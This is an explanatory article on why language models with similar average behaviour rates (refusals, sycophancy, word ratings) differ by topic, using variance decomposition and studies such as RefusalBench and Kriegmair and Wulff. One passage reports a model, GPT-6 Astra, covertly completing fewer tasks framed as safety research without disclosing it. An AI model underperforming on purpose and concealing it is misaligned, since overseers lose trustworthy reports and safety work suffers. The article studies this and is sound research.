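# Idiosyncrasy in language model behaviour: why models that are alike on average differ from topic to topic, and what this means for predicting them

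## What does it mean for two models to be alike on average and different by topic?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text in answer to a prompt. Developers and outside researchers measure how often a model refuses requests, gives up a correct answer to please the user (sycophancy), or games the grading of a task instead of doing it (reward hacking). The result is usually one number per model for each behaviour, and people rank models by it. Idiosyncrasy is a difference between models that this number cannot show, such as when two models refuse equally often overall but on quite different subjects.

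A *behaviour rate* is the share of cases in which a model shows a given behaviour, and a *topic* is the category of situations the rate covers. What counts as a topic depends on the test. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measures sycophancy on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each topic is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. In a test of refusals, the topics might be medicine, law or a political controversy. A model's *profile* is the list of its rates over all topics.

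The table shows the percentage of requests that two invented models, A and B, refuse on each of four topics. The last three columns split these rates into parts.

| Topic | A refuses | B refuses | Average of A and B | Shared pattern | A's idiosyncrasy | B's idiosyncrasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10 | 30 | 20 | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| Law | 30 | 10 | 20 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Chemistry | 50 | 30 | 40 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
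| Politics | 30 | 50 | 40 | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| All four | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models refuse 30 per cent of requests, so they would tie in a ranking by refusal rate. Yet they differ by 20 percentage points on every topic. The correlation between their refusal rates across topics is zero, so knowing where A refuses more than its own average doesn't help predict where B does.

### The five parts of a measured rate

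Any rate in such a table is a sum:

rate = grand mean + shared pattern + level offset + idiosyncrasy + noise

The *grand mean* is the average refusal rate over all models and topics, here 30 per cent. The *shared pattern* is how far the models' average on each topic lies above or below the grand mean. On average, A and B refuse 20 per cent of medical and legal requests and 40 per cent of those on chemistry and politics, so the shared pattern is minus 10 points on medicine and law and plus 10 on the other two. The *level offset* is how far one model's average over topics lies above or below the grand mean. A and B have the same average, so both have a level offset of zero. A third model that refused 20 points more than A on every topic (30, 50, 70 and 50 per cent) would differ from A only in its level offset, and its profile would correlate perfectly with A's.

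*Idiosyncrasy* is what is left of a model's rate on a topic after subtracting the grand mean, the shared pattern, the level offset and noise. Statisticians call it the interaction of model and topic. A's 50 per cent refusal rate on chemistry consists of the grand mean of 30, 10 points because both models refuse more often on chemistry, and 10 points of idiosyncrasy. A refuses 30 per cent of the time on both law and politics, but this is more than expected for law and less than expected for politics.

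*Noise* is variation between repeated answers of the same model to the same prompt. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request one day and answer it the next. The rates in the table are assumed to be exact, but real rates are estimated from a finite number of answers. If a model refuses each request with a probability of 30 per cent, the refusal rate in a sample of twenty will often be between 20 and 40 per cent. This variation is as large as all the idiosyncrasy in the example, so separating the two takes repeated measurement.

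Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, write the same sum in symbols. They had ten language models rate words on scales such as concreteness and morality, so that a word takes the place of a topic. The rating of word i by model j on repetition k is

y(i, j, k) = μ + τ(i) + β(j) + ι(i, j) + ε(i, j, k)

with μ the grand mean, τ the shared pattern, β the level offset, ι the idiosyncrasy and ε the noise. Their own names for τ and β are "trait" and "bias", which invites confusion, because their "trait" belongs to the word and is common to all the models. The important thing in the notation is the pair of indices on ι. A level offset needs only to know the model and a shared pattern only the topic; idiosyncrasy needs both.

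The sum also divides up the variance. In the example, the squared distances of the eight rates from 30 add up to 1,600. The shared pattern accounts for 800 of this, idiosyncrasy for the other 800, and level offset for none. The shared part is this large, even though the two profiles do not correlate at all, because there are only two models. An average of two profiles keeps half of each one's peculiarities, so even profiles with nothing in common tend to have their variance split equally between the shared pattern and idiosyncrasy. With many models, the peculiarities largely cancel, and the average comes closer to what the models share. Estimating the parts properly requires correcting for the peculiarities that remain in the average.

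Suppose someone knows B's rate on every topic and uses those rates to predict A's. The predictions are off by 20 points on every topic. Guessing 30 per cent for every topic is exactly right on law and politics and off by 20 points on medicine and chemistry, for a mean error of 10 points. Copying a similar-looking model is therefore worse than a flat guess, because the copy includes B's own idiosyncrasy. Averaging many other models (the cross-model mean) reduces that problem, but no average of other models can include what is particular to A.

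By this definition, a model is idiosyncratic only relative to a set of models and a set of topics. If we add a third model with exactly A's rates, A's idiosyncrasy falls from 10 points to 6.7 on each topic and B's rises to 13.3, though neither model has changed. The choice of topics also matters. Two models that each refuse 30 per cent of medical requests look identical on medicine, even if one refuses questions about drug doses and the other refuses questions about abortion.

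### Real models, and an older case

Some real models are like the invented pair. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test that uses biological research prompts, found that models with similar overall refusal rates can have different patterns of refusal. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives refusal rates by topic for two models whose overall rates also differ. The researchers gave a range of models survey questions on ten political topics, each preceded by a short biography of a simulated user. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 29.7 per cent of these prompts at the first attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 per cent.

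Llama and Haiku differ by more than a level offset, which would have Llama refusing about 12 points more on every topic. On Gaza, Llama refused 59 per cent of prompts and Haiku 4.5 per cent, a gap of more than 54 points. On abortion, Haiku refused 72 per cent and Llama no more than 59 per cent, since Llama refused no topic more often than Gaza. Some of Haiku's high rate on abortion is shared pattern rather than idiosyncrasy, because abortion was the most-refused topic for four of the five models that refused at least 1 per cent of prompts. The rates are also specific to this set-up, in which Haiku and Llama both refused simulated conservatives more often than simulated liberals.

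Psychologists met the same problem in people long before. For much of the twentieth century they looked for traits such as aggressiveness by averaging a person's behaviour over many situations and treating the variation between situations as error. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that this throws away much of what is distinctive about a person. Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each and recorded their behaviour in five situations: a peer teased or threatened the child, a peer made a friendly approach, or an adult praised, warned or punished the child. The researchers then expressed each child's behaviour relative to what was normal for all the children in that situation, which takes out the shared pattern. (What they call a profile is this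 set of deviations, not the raw rates.)

Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than the others when a peer approached in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive in response to those friendly approaches. Like A and B, the two children differ from situation to situation but have about the same average over all five, as Macmillan's *Personality in context*, a textbook figure built on these data, shows.

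These deviations could still be noise. To check, the researchers split the observations into two sets and correlated each child's deviations in one set with the same child's deviations in the other. If the deviations were only chance, the correlations would average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. The effect also held within the three unpleasant situations alone, where the correlation for verbal aggression was 0.48. The same test applies to language models, and it doesn't require assuming that models have personalities. A deviation that recurs in fresh measurements is not noise, and how reliably deviations recur may differ a lot between behaviours.

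### Recognising a model's prose

In research on language models, "idiosyncrasy" can also mean a peculiarity of writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same kinds of prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. A classifier trained on 10,000 answers per model correctly identified the source of the remaining answers 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

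To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers damaged the texts in various ways and trained it again:

- With the punctuation gone and the words in random order, accuracy was still 88.9 per cent, so word choice carries most of the signal.
- A much simpler classifier that saw only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5 per cent. Typical markers were "certainly" for ChatGPT and "based on" for Claude.
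- With every word replaced by a filler, so that only bold type, headings, bullet points and other formatting remained, accuracy was 73.1 per cent.
- After another model had paraphrased the answers it was 91.4 per cent, and after a one-paragraph summary 58.1 per cent.

Kriegmair and Wulff take the signal to be mostly surface style, like a person's habit of ticking "strongly agree" on every line of a questionnaire. A good part of the signal survives paraphrasing and summarising, which counts somewhat against that reading. But the part that survives may not be conduct either. Sun and colleagues describe ChatGPT's answers as more detailed and Claude's as more concise, and that difference can survive a rewrite on any topic. In the terms of the sum above, a habit that a model shows equally on all topics is a level offset in writing. The classifier could do very well using such habits even if the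 models had no idiosyncrasy of conduct.

How easily an observer can tell A from B by a single answer can be a poor guide to how much their refusal profiles differ. If the two models wrote identical prose and refused in identical words, the observer could go only by the topic and whether the model refused. An observer who knew both profiles would then name the right model just 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by guessing. On medicine, for instance, the best policy is to say "B" after a refusal and "A" after a reply, which is right for 30 per cent of B's answers and 90 per cent of A's. If the two models instead had the same profile, but A began every reply with "certainly" and B never did, one reply would identify the model but tell the observer nothing about which requests either model refuses.

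Identifying the source of a text has since become easier. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked current models to name the source of a text with no special training and no list of candidates. The three best named the right company for about 98 per cent or more of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, citing cues such as the spaces around Claude's dashes and GPT's missing serial commas. They rarely named the exact model, and the best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Models from the same company therefore seem to share a style. Style can also pass to another company's models. The same three models mistook at least 89 per cent of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's, which fits reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's output. Sun and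 colleagues produced a similar effect on purpose. After they trained two different models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent. These results don't show whether Kimi K3 also refuses what Claude refuses, which would have to be measured separately.

### Why averages are not enough

Tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a model may encounter in use, as Blandfort and Pawar note. Developers therefore judge untested situations from tested ones, and new models partly from the record of older ones. If models differ only in level, testing a new model on a few topics is enough to predict its behaviour on all of them. If models have a strong shared pattern, older models are a fair guide to which topics will cause problems for a new one. Idiosyncrasy makes both kinds of prediction less reliable. A tester who tried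 A only on medicine would find a refusal rate of 10 per cent and have no reason to expect 50 per cent on chemistry. B's results would not help the tester predict this, because B refuses 30 per cent of the time on both topics.

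## How alike are models overall, and how far apart on particular topics?

The best-known evidence that language models are alike comes from requests with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such requests, including one for a social-media motto, from real chatbot conversations. They had each of more than 70 models answer every request 50 times. They compared answers by converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

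In a comparison of 25 models, different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same nine-word motto. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

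Part of this similarity comes from how it was measured. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to one request share a subject, a format and a tone, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. They sorted answers from the original study by idea. Pairs of answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, the share above 0.8 was two to three times as high, so some convergence remains. Neither team measured how far people would converge on the same requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and 90 per cent of 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original models mentioned a river.

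### One-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, used a simpler test that needs no embeddings and includes a comparison with people. The study asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees and hammer 95 per cent of the tools. When asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. Agreement was much weaker in categories without an obvious example. When the models were asked for a virtue, the most common answer, honesty, made up 23 per cent.

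For 20 of the categories, psychologists had already recorded which example people name first. The most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers on average, and 36 per cent of the people's. The comparison is rough because the people were American students around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. The gap remained when Parikh gave each model a single vote, so repetition by the same model doesn't explain it. In the 14 categories with full data on people, the most common answer then got 75 per cent of the models' votes and 34 per cent of the people's.

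Parikh also scored how far each model departs from the others. An answer that the other models give with probability p scores −log₂ p bits, so it scores 1 bit if half of them would give it and 2 bits if a quarter would. The models' average scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft.

Some of the departures are noise. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, scored 3.04 bits, among the highest. When Parikh reran it at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, its score fell to 0.94, the lowest of all. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, answered "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit in all eight runs.

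Models that depart from the most common answer also tend to agree on the alternative. Mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup, and mango 77 per cent of the fruits other than apple. Fable's mango is therefore the usual second choice, and Fable stands out on fruit because it never chooses apple. After Parikh accounted for how often each model departs and how unusual its choices tend to be, models from the same family still shared particular rare answers. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar model was from the same family, compared with 43 expected from these general tendencies alone. No single pair of models stood out in the same way, but 96 one-word answers are too few to detect most such pairs.

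The common answers also depend less on the prompt's wording than the differences between models do. When Parikh dropped the instruction to reply with one word, most of the strong favourites kept about the same share. The scores for how much each model departs from the others changed much more, and correlated at only 0.58 with the earlier scores.

### Refusing at similar rates, but not the same requests

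Models differ much more when deciding whether to refuse a request, which involves judging risk, than when naming a tree. *RefusalBench*, the biology test mentioned earlier, consists of 141 requests about protein design in 47 groups of three. Within each group, only the protein changes, making one request benign, one borderline and one dual-use (able to serve research or do harm). The researchers put each request to 19 models five times, and a panel of other models judged whether the answers were refusals. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of five models refused.

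| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 65.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3 | 15.7 | 42.1 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 come closest to the invented models A and B. Their overall refusal rates are similar, differing by 9 points. A constant difference in refusal rate can't explain the variation between kinds of request, since GPT-5.5 refused benign requests 25 points more often than Opus and borderline requests 40 points less often. The models also differed by task, with GPT-5.5 refusing 97 per cent of requests to write data-analysis scripts and Opus refusing just under half.

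These gaps are too large to be noise, since each rate for a risk level is based on about 235 answers. The refusals are also steady. Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, differed on whether to refuse in only six of 703 matched pairs of answers.

Models can also have very different refusal rates but similar patterns of refusal. The researchers grouped the models by how strongly their refusals correlated across the 141 requests. One group contained four Claude models, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Their overall refusal rates range from 20.7 to 94.6 per cent, but all of them refuse more of the dual-use requests than of the benign ones. GPT-5.5 was in the other group, with ten models that each refuse less than 10 per cent of requests. A ranking by refusal rate would instead put GPT-5.5 next to the Claude models and GPT-5.4 Mini far below them.

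The most striking correlation, and the least secure, is a negative one between refusals by DeepSeek R1 and those by all four Claude models, at −0.23 to −0.33. The researchers conclude that R1 and Claude follow opposite logics, with R1 refusing scripting tasks and Claude refusing the tasks whose results are easiest to put to use. Their average refusal rates are also very different, at 0.3 per cent for R1 and 75 to 91 per cent for the Claude models. R1's rate amounts to about two refusals in 705 answers, too few to support a correlation. The negative figures seem to depend on a broader count that puts R1's rate on benign requests at 11.9 per cent, but this count includes off-topic answers and truncated ones, and a truncated answer isn't a decision to refuse.

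Even the well-measured profiles may reflect more than the models themselves. Almost all refusals from Claude models (99.8 per cent) cited safety policy, so the researchers suspect that Anthropic filters requests before they reach the model. If so, the refusal rates describe the service a customer uses, and the same model without the filter might have a different profile.

Which models resemble each other also depends on the subject. Pan and Xu (2026), cited in *RefusalBench*, found that models from China refuse politically sensitive requests in Chinese much more often than other models do. *RefusalBench* found no effect of country of origin on refusals in biology, though with only six Asian models it could have missed a moderate one. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, 94.6 per cent, while DeepSeek V3.2, also Chinese, refused 0.6 per cent of requests. Results also differ between political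 topics, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' figures for Gaza and abortion show.

### Choosing a subject, and working less well on one

In all these tests, the user sets the subject. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) instead gave 16 open models short openings with no topic, such as "Actually,", and omitted the formatting that normally marks a user's message. Each model wrote 16,000 texts, and another model labelled them by subject.

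The four model families wrote about different things, although programming and mathematics were among the five most common subjects in every family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models devoted 27.1 per cent of their texts to programming and 24.6 per cent to mathematics. Meta's Llama models wrote most often about literature, which made up 9.1 per cent of their texts. Religion made up 4.6 per cent of the texts from DeepSeek models and less than 0.05 per cent of those from GPT-OSS. Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

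Each model's shares add up to 100 per cent, so similar averages are guaranteed, and models can differ only in how they divide their writing among topics. Chance is not a plausible explanation for these differences, because there were many texts and the results held when Kwon and Zou split the prompts at random. But most of the difference is between model families. On a scale where 1 means identical shares, the larger and smaller GPT-OSS models had a similarity of 0.94. DeepSeek was the only family whose models differed much from one another.

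These preferences may be a poor guide to how the models behave in use. With the normal chat formatting restored, models often just asked the user what to discuss. GPT-OSS models also wrote about law less often than any other family, in under 0.2 per cent of their texts, yet they don't necessarily do worse on tests of legal knowledge.

OpenAI found a more practically important difference in one of its own models. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports results on matched coding tasks, which OpenAI described to the model either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the tasks were described as capabilities research and about 10 per cent when they were described as safety research. Its responses did not disclose that the safety work was worse. An earlier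 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

This is a small version of the table in the previous section, with two models and two topics. Subtracting Sol's gap of about zero from Astra's gap of 6 points removes the level offset and the shared pattern, leaving the interaction of model and topic. The interaction is unlikely to be due to chance, because OpenAI saw the gap grow during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

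A general safety score would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes it as less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The two findings concern different behaviours, so they don't conflict, and the overview doesn't show that the models are equal on average. But someone choosing by overall record would pick Astra, and could then get worse work on safety research.

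### How likeness and divergence can both hold

The tests measure different things, which explains some of the apparent conflict. The studies of open-ended requests compare what models write when they answer, while refusal rates measure how often they decline to. Two models could give nearly the same reply to every request they both accept and still accept different requests. Similarly, models with nearly equal exam scores can get different questions right.

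But models can also be both very alike and very different within a single set of measurements. In an older example, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025. Each request invited the model to break one of ten safety policies, on subjects from misinformation to privacy, and the score is the percentage of safe answers.

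The models had much in common. On average they gave safe answers 95.7 per cent of the time on misinformation and 24.3 per cent on privacy and impersonation. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average, 86.2 per cent, but scored 45.5 per cent on privacy. Cohere's Command R had the lowest average, 52.4 per cent, but scored 90.9 per cent on misinformation. The models also differed more on some topics than on others, with scores ranging from 77 to 100 per cent on misinformation and from 9 to 100 per cent on sexually explicit content.

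The published means and standard deviations are enough to divide up the variance of the 200 scores, although Contreras does not do so:

- The shared pattern accounts for about 64 per cent.
- Level offsets account for about 15 per cent.
- Idiosyncrasy and noise together account for the remaining 21 per cent.

With these proportions, the profiles of two models picked at random would correlate at about 0.74, but the models would still typically be about 18 points apart on any one topic after subtracting the difference between their averages. That is a large gap for someone who wants to use a model on one particular topic. The correlation is high because the topics differ so much from each other. When scores run from 24 to 96 per cent, a gap of 18 points changes the order of the topics only slightly.

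Part of that gap is noise, which can't be measured directly because Contreras collected only one answer per request. But the noise has an upper limit, because the variance of a rate measured on n answers is at most p(1 − p)/n, where p is the model's true rate. With the 20 to 25 requests that Contreras kept for each topic, and a true rate of 75 per cent, this gives a typical error of up to about 9 points. Over the whole table, noise can explain at most roughly two-fifths of the 21 per cent. Idiosyncrasy makes up the rest, at least an eighth of all the variance, unless the model that scored the answers was consistently harsher on some models for some topics. The typical gap between two models would be about 14 points even with the largest possible amount of noise removed.

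It is much harder to say which particular differences are real. Five models averaged between 85.3 and 86.2 per cent, and Contreras found no pair of models whose averages differed significantly after correcting for the number of comparisons. Reversals of order on single topics are just as uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 86.0 per cent and Grok 3 averaged 68.7, but Sonnet fell to 31.8 per cent on its worst topic, while Grok never scored below 40.9. Grok was therefore ahead on at least one topic despite trailing by 17 points overall. The scores of 31.8 and 40.9 per cent correspond to 7 and 9 safe answers out of 22, and a difference of two answers could easily vanish if the models answered the same requests again.

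## How is idiosyncrasy measured, and how large is it?

Contreras's safety test could not separate idiosyncrasy from noise, because each model answered each request only once. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of language models' benchmark scores in different languages, has the same limitation. It uses only one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language, and leaves out the interaction of all three because including it "would simply re-label noise".

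Repeated answers solve the problem. The spread of a model's answers to the same item (a single prompt, such as an exam question or a word to rate) shows how large the noise is. Let σ²(ι) be the variance of idiosyncrasy and σ²(ε) the variance of the noise in a single answer. After subtracting the shared pattern and the level offsets, a researcher who averages K answers for each pair of model and item will find that these averages vary from pair to pair with variance

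σ²(ι) + σ²(ε)/K

The spread of the repeats gives σ²(ε), and subtracting σ²(ε)/K leaves σ²(ι). With K = 1 there is no spread to observe, so the data give only the sum of σ²(ι) and σ²(ε). Every model must also answer every item, because if A answered only chemistry questions and B only legal ones, a gap between them could come from the models, the subjects or the combination of the two.

Mischel and Shoda's check on the children at the summer camp relies on the same arithmetic. The expected correlation between the deviations in two separate rounds of measurement is σ²(ι) divided by the sum above, so it rises towards 1 as K grows.

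For *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 answers from each model to each wording, enough to separate idiosyncrasy from noise. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas. Idiosyncrasy accounted for 12.1 per cent of the variance in originality and noise for 10.6 per cent. With one answer per wording, the two could not have been separated. Together they would have made up 22.6 per cent of the variance, nearly half of it noise, and the deviations in two such rounds would have correlated at only about 0.53. For averages of 100 answers, the same formula gives more than 0.99. For the number of ideas per answer, noise would have made up about three-quarters of the combined variance. All ten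 prompts set the same task, so these results measure idiosyncrasy towards the wording of a request, not its topic.

### What repeats can and cannot fix

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove noise well. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran reasoning tests 30 times each and found that scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7. One cause, which Haase and colleagues mention, is that servers process many requests in parallel. This can change a model's output even when the model always picks its most probable word.

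Temperature also changes the quantity that researchers are trying to measure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models question by question. Subtracting B's score from A's on each question removes the shared pattern, and taking the variance of the differences removes the gap between the two averages. What remains has two parts:

variance of (A − B) = variance of the lasting differences + average noise

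The lasting differences are the pair's idiosyncrasy. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, they made up more than half of the total difference at temperature 0.2 and less than half at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. This makes sense when answers are either right or wrong. A model that gets a question right 60 per cent of the time at a high temperature may get it right nearly every time at a low one, so an occasional difference from other models becomes a lasting one. A figure for idiosyncrasy therefore applies only to the temperature at which researchers measured it.

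Wang found that noise tends to be larger than the lasting differences at the more usual temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems with around 1,000 answers per model and problem, the standard error due to lasting differences was typically less than half of that due to noise. Variance is the square of standard error, so idiosyncrasy typically made up less than a fifth of the total variance. Wang compared pairs of models with similar overall scores and tested only correctness, so the result may not carry over to refusals or flattery.

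*ReasonBENCH* divides the variance in 12 models' scores by source and attributes 0.6 per cent to "repeat effects". That figure covers only entire runs that went better or worse than others. Changes from run to run on a single question are also noise, but they are part of the 26.7 per cent that Potatmitis and colleagues could not explain. They list the interactions of model with benchmark and of model with question among the largest sources of variance, but don't give a separate figure for either.

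A topic needs several items as well as several repeats. Asking A the same medical question a thousand times shows very precisely how A treats that question, and little about medicine. If each topic has n items and each item K repeats, a model's measured deviation on a topic has variance

σ²(topic) + σ²(item)/n + σ²(ε)/(nK)

Here σ²(topic) is idiosyncrasy towards the topic as a whole, and σ²(item) is idiosyncrasy towards particular items within it. More repeats shrink only the last term, whereas more items shrink the last two. Neither reduces the effects of choices that stay the same throughout a test, such as temperature and scoring method. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that these effects shrink only when researchers average over tests that use different temperatures and scoring methods.

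### Ten models and 107,083 words

The largest study to separate idiosyncrasy from noise is Kriegmair and Wulff's. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including two each from OpenAI and Alibaba. Each model rated 107,083 words five times on each of 14 scales, at temperature 1. About 74.9 million ratings remained after unusable answers were discarded. The scales come from psychological studies of people, and the prompts follow those studies' instructions. For one scale, for example, the models had to rate how strongly a word's meaning is associated with male or female behaviour, from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine), and answer with only a number.

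They then fitted their equation, y = μ + τ + β + ι + ε, to each scale separately as a crossed random-effects model. "Crossed" means that every language model rates every word. "Random effects" means that the method treats the shared pattern's values for the words, the models' level offsets, the idiosyncrasies and the noise each as draws from their own bell curve. It estimates the widths of the four curves together from all the ratings. Squaring a curve's width gives its variance, and each component's share is its variance divided by the sum of all four.

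On average over the 14 scales, the shared pattern accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9 per cent. Level offsets and noise made up the remaining 51 per cent. Idiosyncrasy varied widely between scales:

- It was smallest for valence, which is how positive or negative a word is, at 4.8 per cent.
- On the five scales for how strongly people experience something through a sense, such as sight or taste, it averaged 14.3 per cent.
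- For arousal, which is how exciting or calming a word is, it was 22.6 per cent.
- It was largest for gender association, at 34.0 per cent.

Five repeats are enough to show much of this. Even if the whole 51 per cent were noise, the deviations in two independent sets of five ratings would correlate at about 0.62, going by the average shares, compared with 0.25 for two single ratings.

A variance can't be negative, so an estimate of it may come out slightly above zero even when no idiosyncrasy exists. To measure this error, Kriegmair and Wulff generated artificial ratings with the same shared pattern, level offsets and noise as the real ones, but no idiosyncrasy, and fitted the full equation to them. In 100 such simulations per scale, the estimated idiosyncrasy stayed below 0.033 per cent of the variance. Even the 4.8 per cent estimated for valence in the real ratings is more than a hundred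 times that.

The simulation rules out noise, but idiosyncrasy could still have other uninteresting causes. One is that some models may keep their ratings closer to the middle of the scale, which the equation doesn't correct for. Suppose the models' average ratings for three words are 2 points below the middle, in the middle and 2 points above it, and one model's ratings are 1 below, in the middle and 1 above. That model puts the words in the same order as the average, but the equation assigns it idiosyncrasies of +1, 0 and −1. Misreading a scale would also add to idiosyncrasy. For example, the arousal prompt ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, and a model might sometimes have used 9 for excited.

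### Do a model's deviations hang together?

Kriegmair and Wulff tested whether a model's deviations on one scale help to predict its deviations on another, which they would not if its quirks were unrelated. They took each scale in turn, such as gender association, and predicted a model's deviations on it from the same model's deviations on the other 13 scales. They fitted the prediction on four-fifths of the words and checked it on the rest. Then they tried to predict the same deviations from each of the other nine models' deviations on those 13 scales.

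Averaged over scales, a model's own deviations explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance as another model's deviations did, depending on the model. When Kriegmair and Wulff used the raw ratings instead, the ratios were lower, at 1.16 to 1.49, because raw ratings include the shared pattern, which any of the models' ratings can predict. The higher ratios also suggest that the models differ in more than how much they avoid the ends of the scale. If each model only stretched or compressed the shared pattern, other models' deviations should predict about as well as its own.

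These ratios don't show how good the predictions were. A ratio of 2 could mean that a model's own deviations explained 60 per cent of the variance and another model's explained 30, or that they explained 2 per cent and 1. The ratios also don't show whether a model deviates in the same direction on related words, such as medical words, which would be idiosyncrasy by topic. If a model's deviations on single words were unrelated, they would largely cancel in an average over a topic's words, and the 16.9 per cent would shrink.

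Kriegmair and Wulff's prompts don't support their broad claim that by rating so many words, a model effectively reveals how it would evaluate virtually any situation. For morality, the models rated how far they relate a word to "morality, rules or any other thing that governs my behavior", so a model could give both "theft" and "honesty" a 7 whether or not it would help someone steal or lie. The models also answered with just a number, after little or no reasoning. When a model refused to rate a word, the researchers asked again with a prompt that stressed the scientific purpose or gave the model a role to play. This was sensible for collecting ratings, but it removed refusals, the only kind of conduct the study could have recorded. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the deviations persist when words appear in context, and whether they predict any behaviour.

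### How much is 16.9 per cent?

A share of the total variance can be misleading, because the total includes level offsets and noise. Someone who wants to know whether one model's profile resembles another's needs only the shared pattern and idiosyncrasy. If researchers could measure two profiles without noise, the expected correlation between them would be

shared pattern / (shared pattern + idiosyncrasy)

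The table gives the shares of variance in per cent, with this correlation in the last column.

| Measurement | Shared pattern | Level offset | Idiosyncrasy | Noise | Correlation of two profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ratings, average of 14 scales (Kriegmair and Wulff) | 32.1 | 51.0, including noise | 16.9 | see level offset | 0.66 |
| Originality of ideas (Haase and colleagues) | 36.4 | 40.9 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 0.75 |
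| Number of ideas (Haase and colleagues) | 4.2 | 51.3 | 10.8 | 33.7 | 0.28 |

Idiosyncrasy takes up a similar share of the variance in originality and in the number of ideas. But the models largely agree on which wordings bring out original ideas, and hardly agree on which bring out many. The number of ideas depends so little on the wording that even a modest amount of idiosyncrasy outweighs the shared pattern. For word ratings, about a third of what is left after removing level offsets and noise is idiosyncrasy. (The model-specific share, a related figure for predictions from other models, depends on how many models go into the average.)

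### Right and wrong answers

Dividing up variance works well for ratings, but less well for outcomes with two possibilities, such as refusing a request or getting an exam question right. A model with a level offset of plus 20 percentage points can't refuse 20 points more than average on a topic where the average is 95 per cent. Psychologists who study exams avoid this problem by using the logit of a probability p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)) and has no upper or lower limit. A logit of 0 is a probability of 50 per cent, a logit of 1 is 73 per cent and a logit of 3 is 95 per cent.

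The simplest formula of this kind is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. With language models as the examinees, the probability p(i, j) that model j answers item i correctly is given by

logit p(i, j) = θ(j) + e(i)

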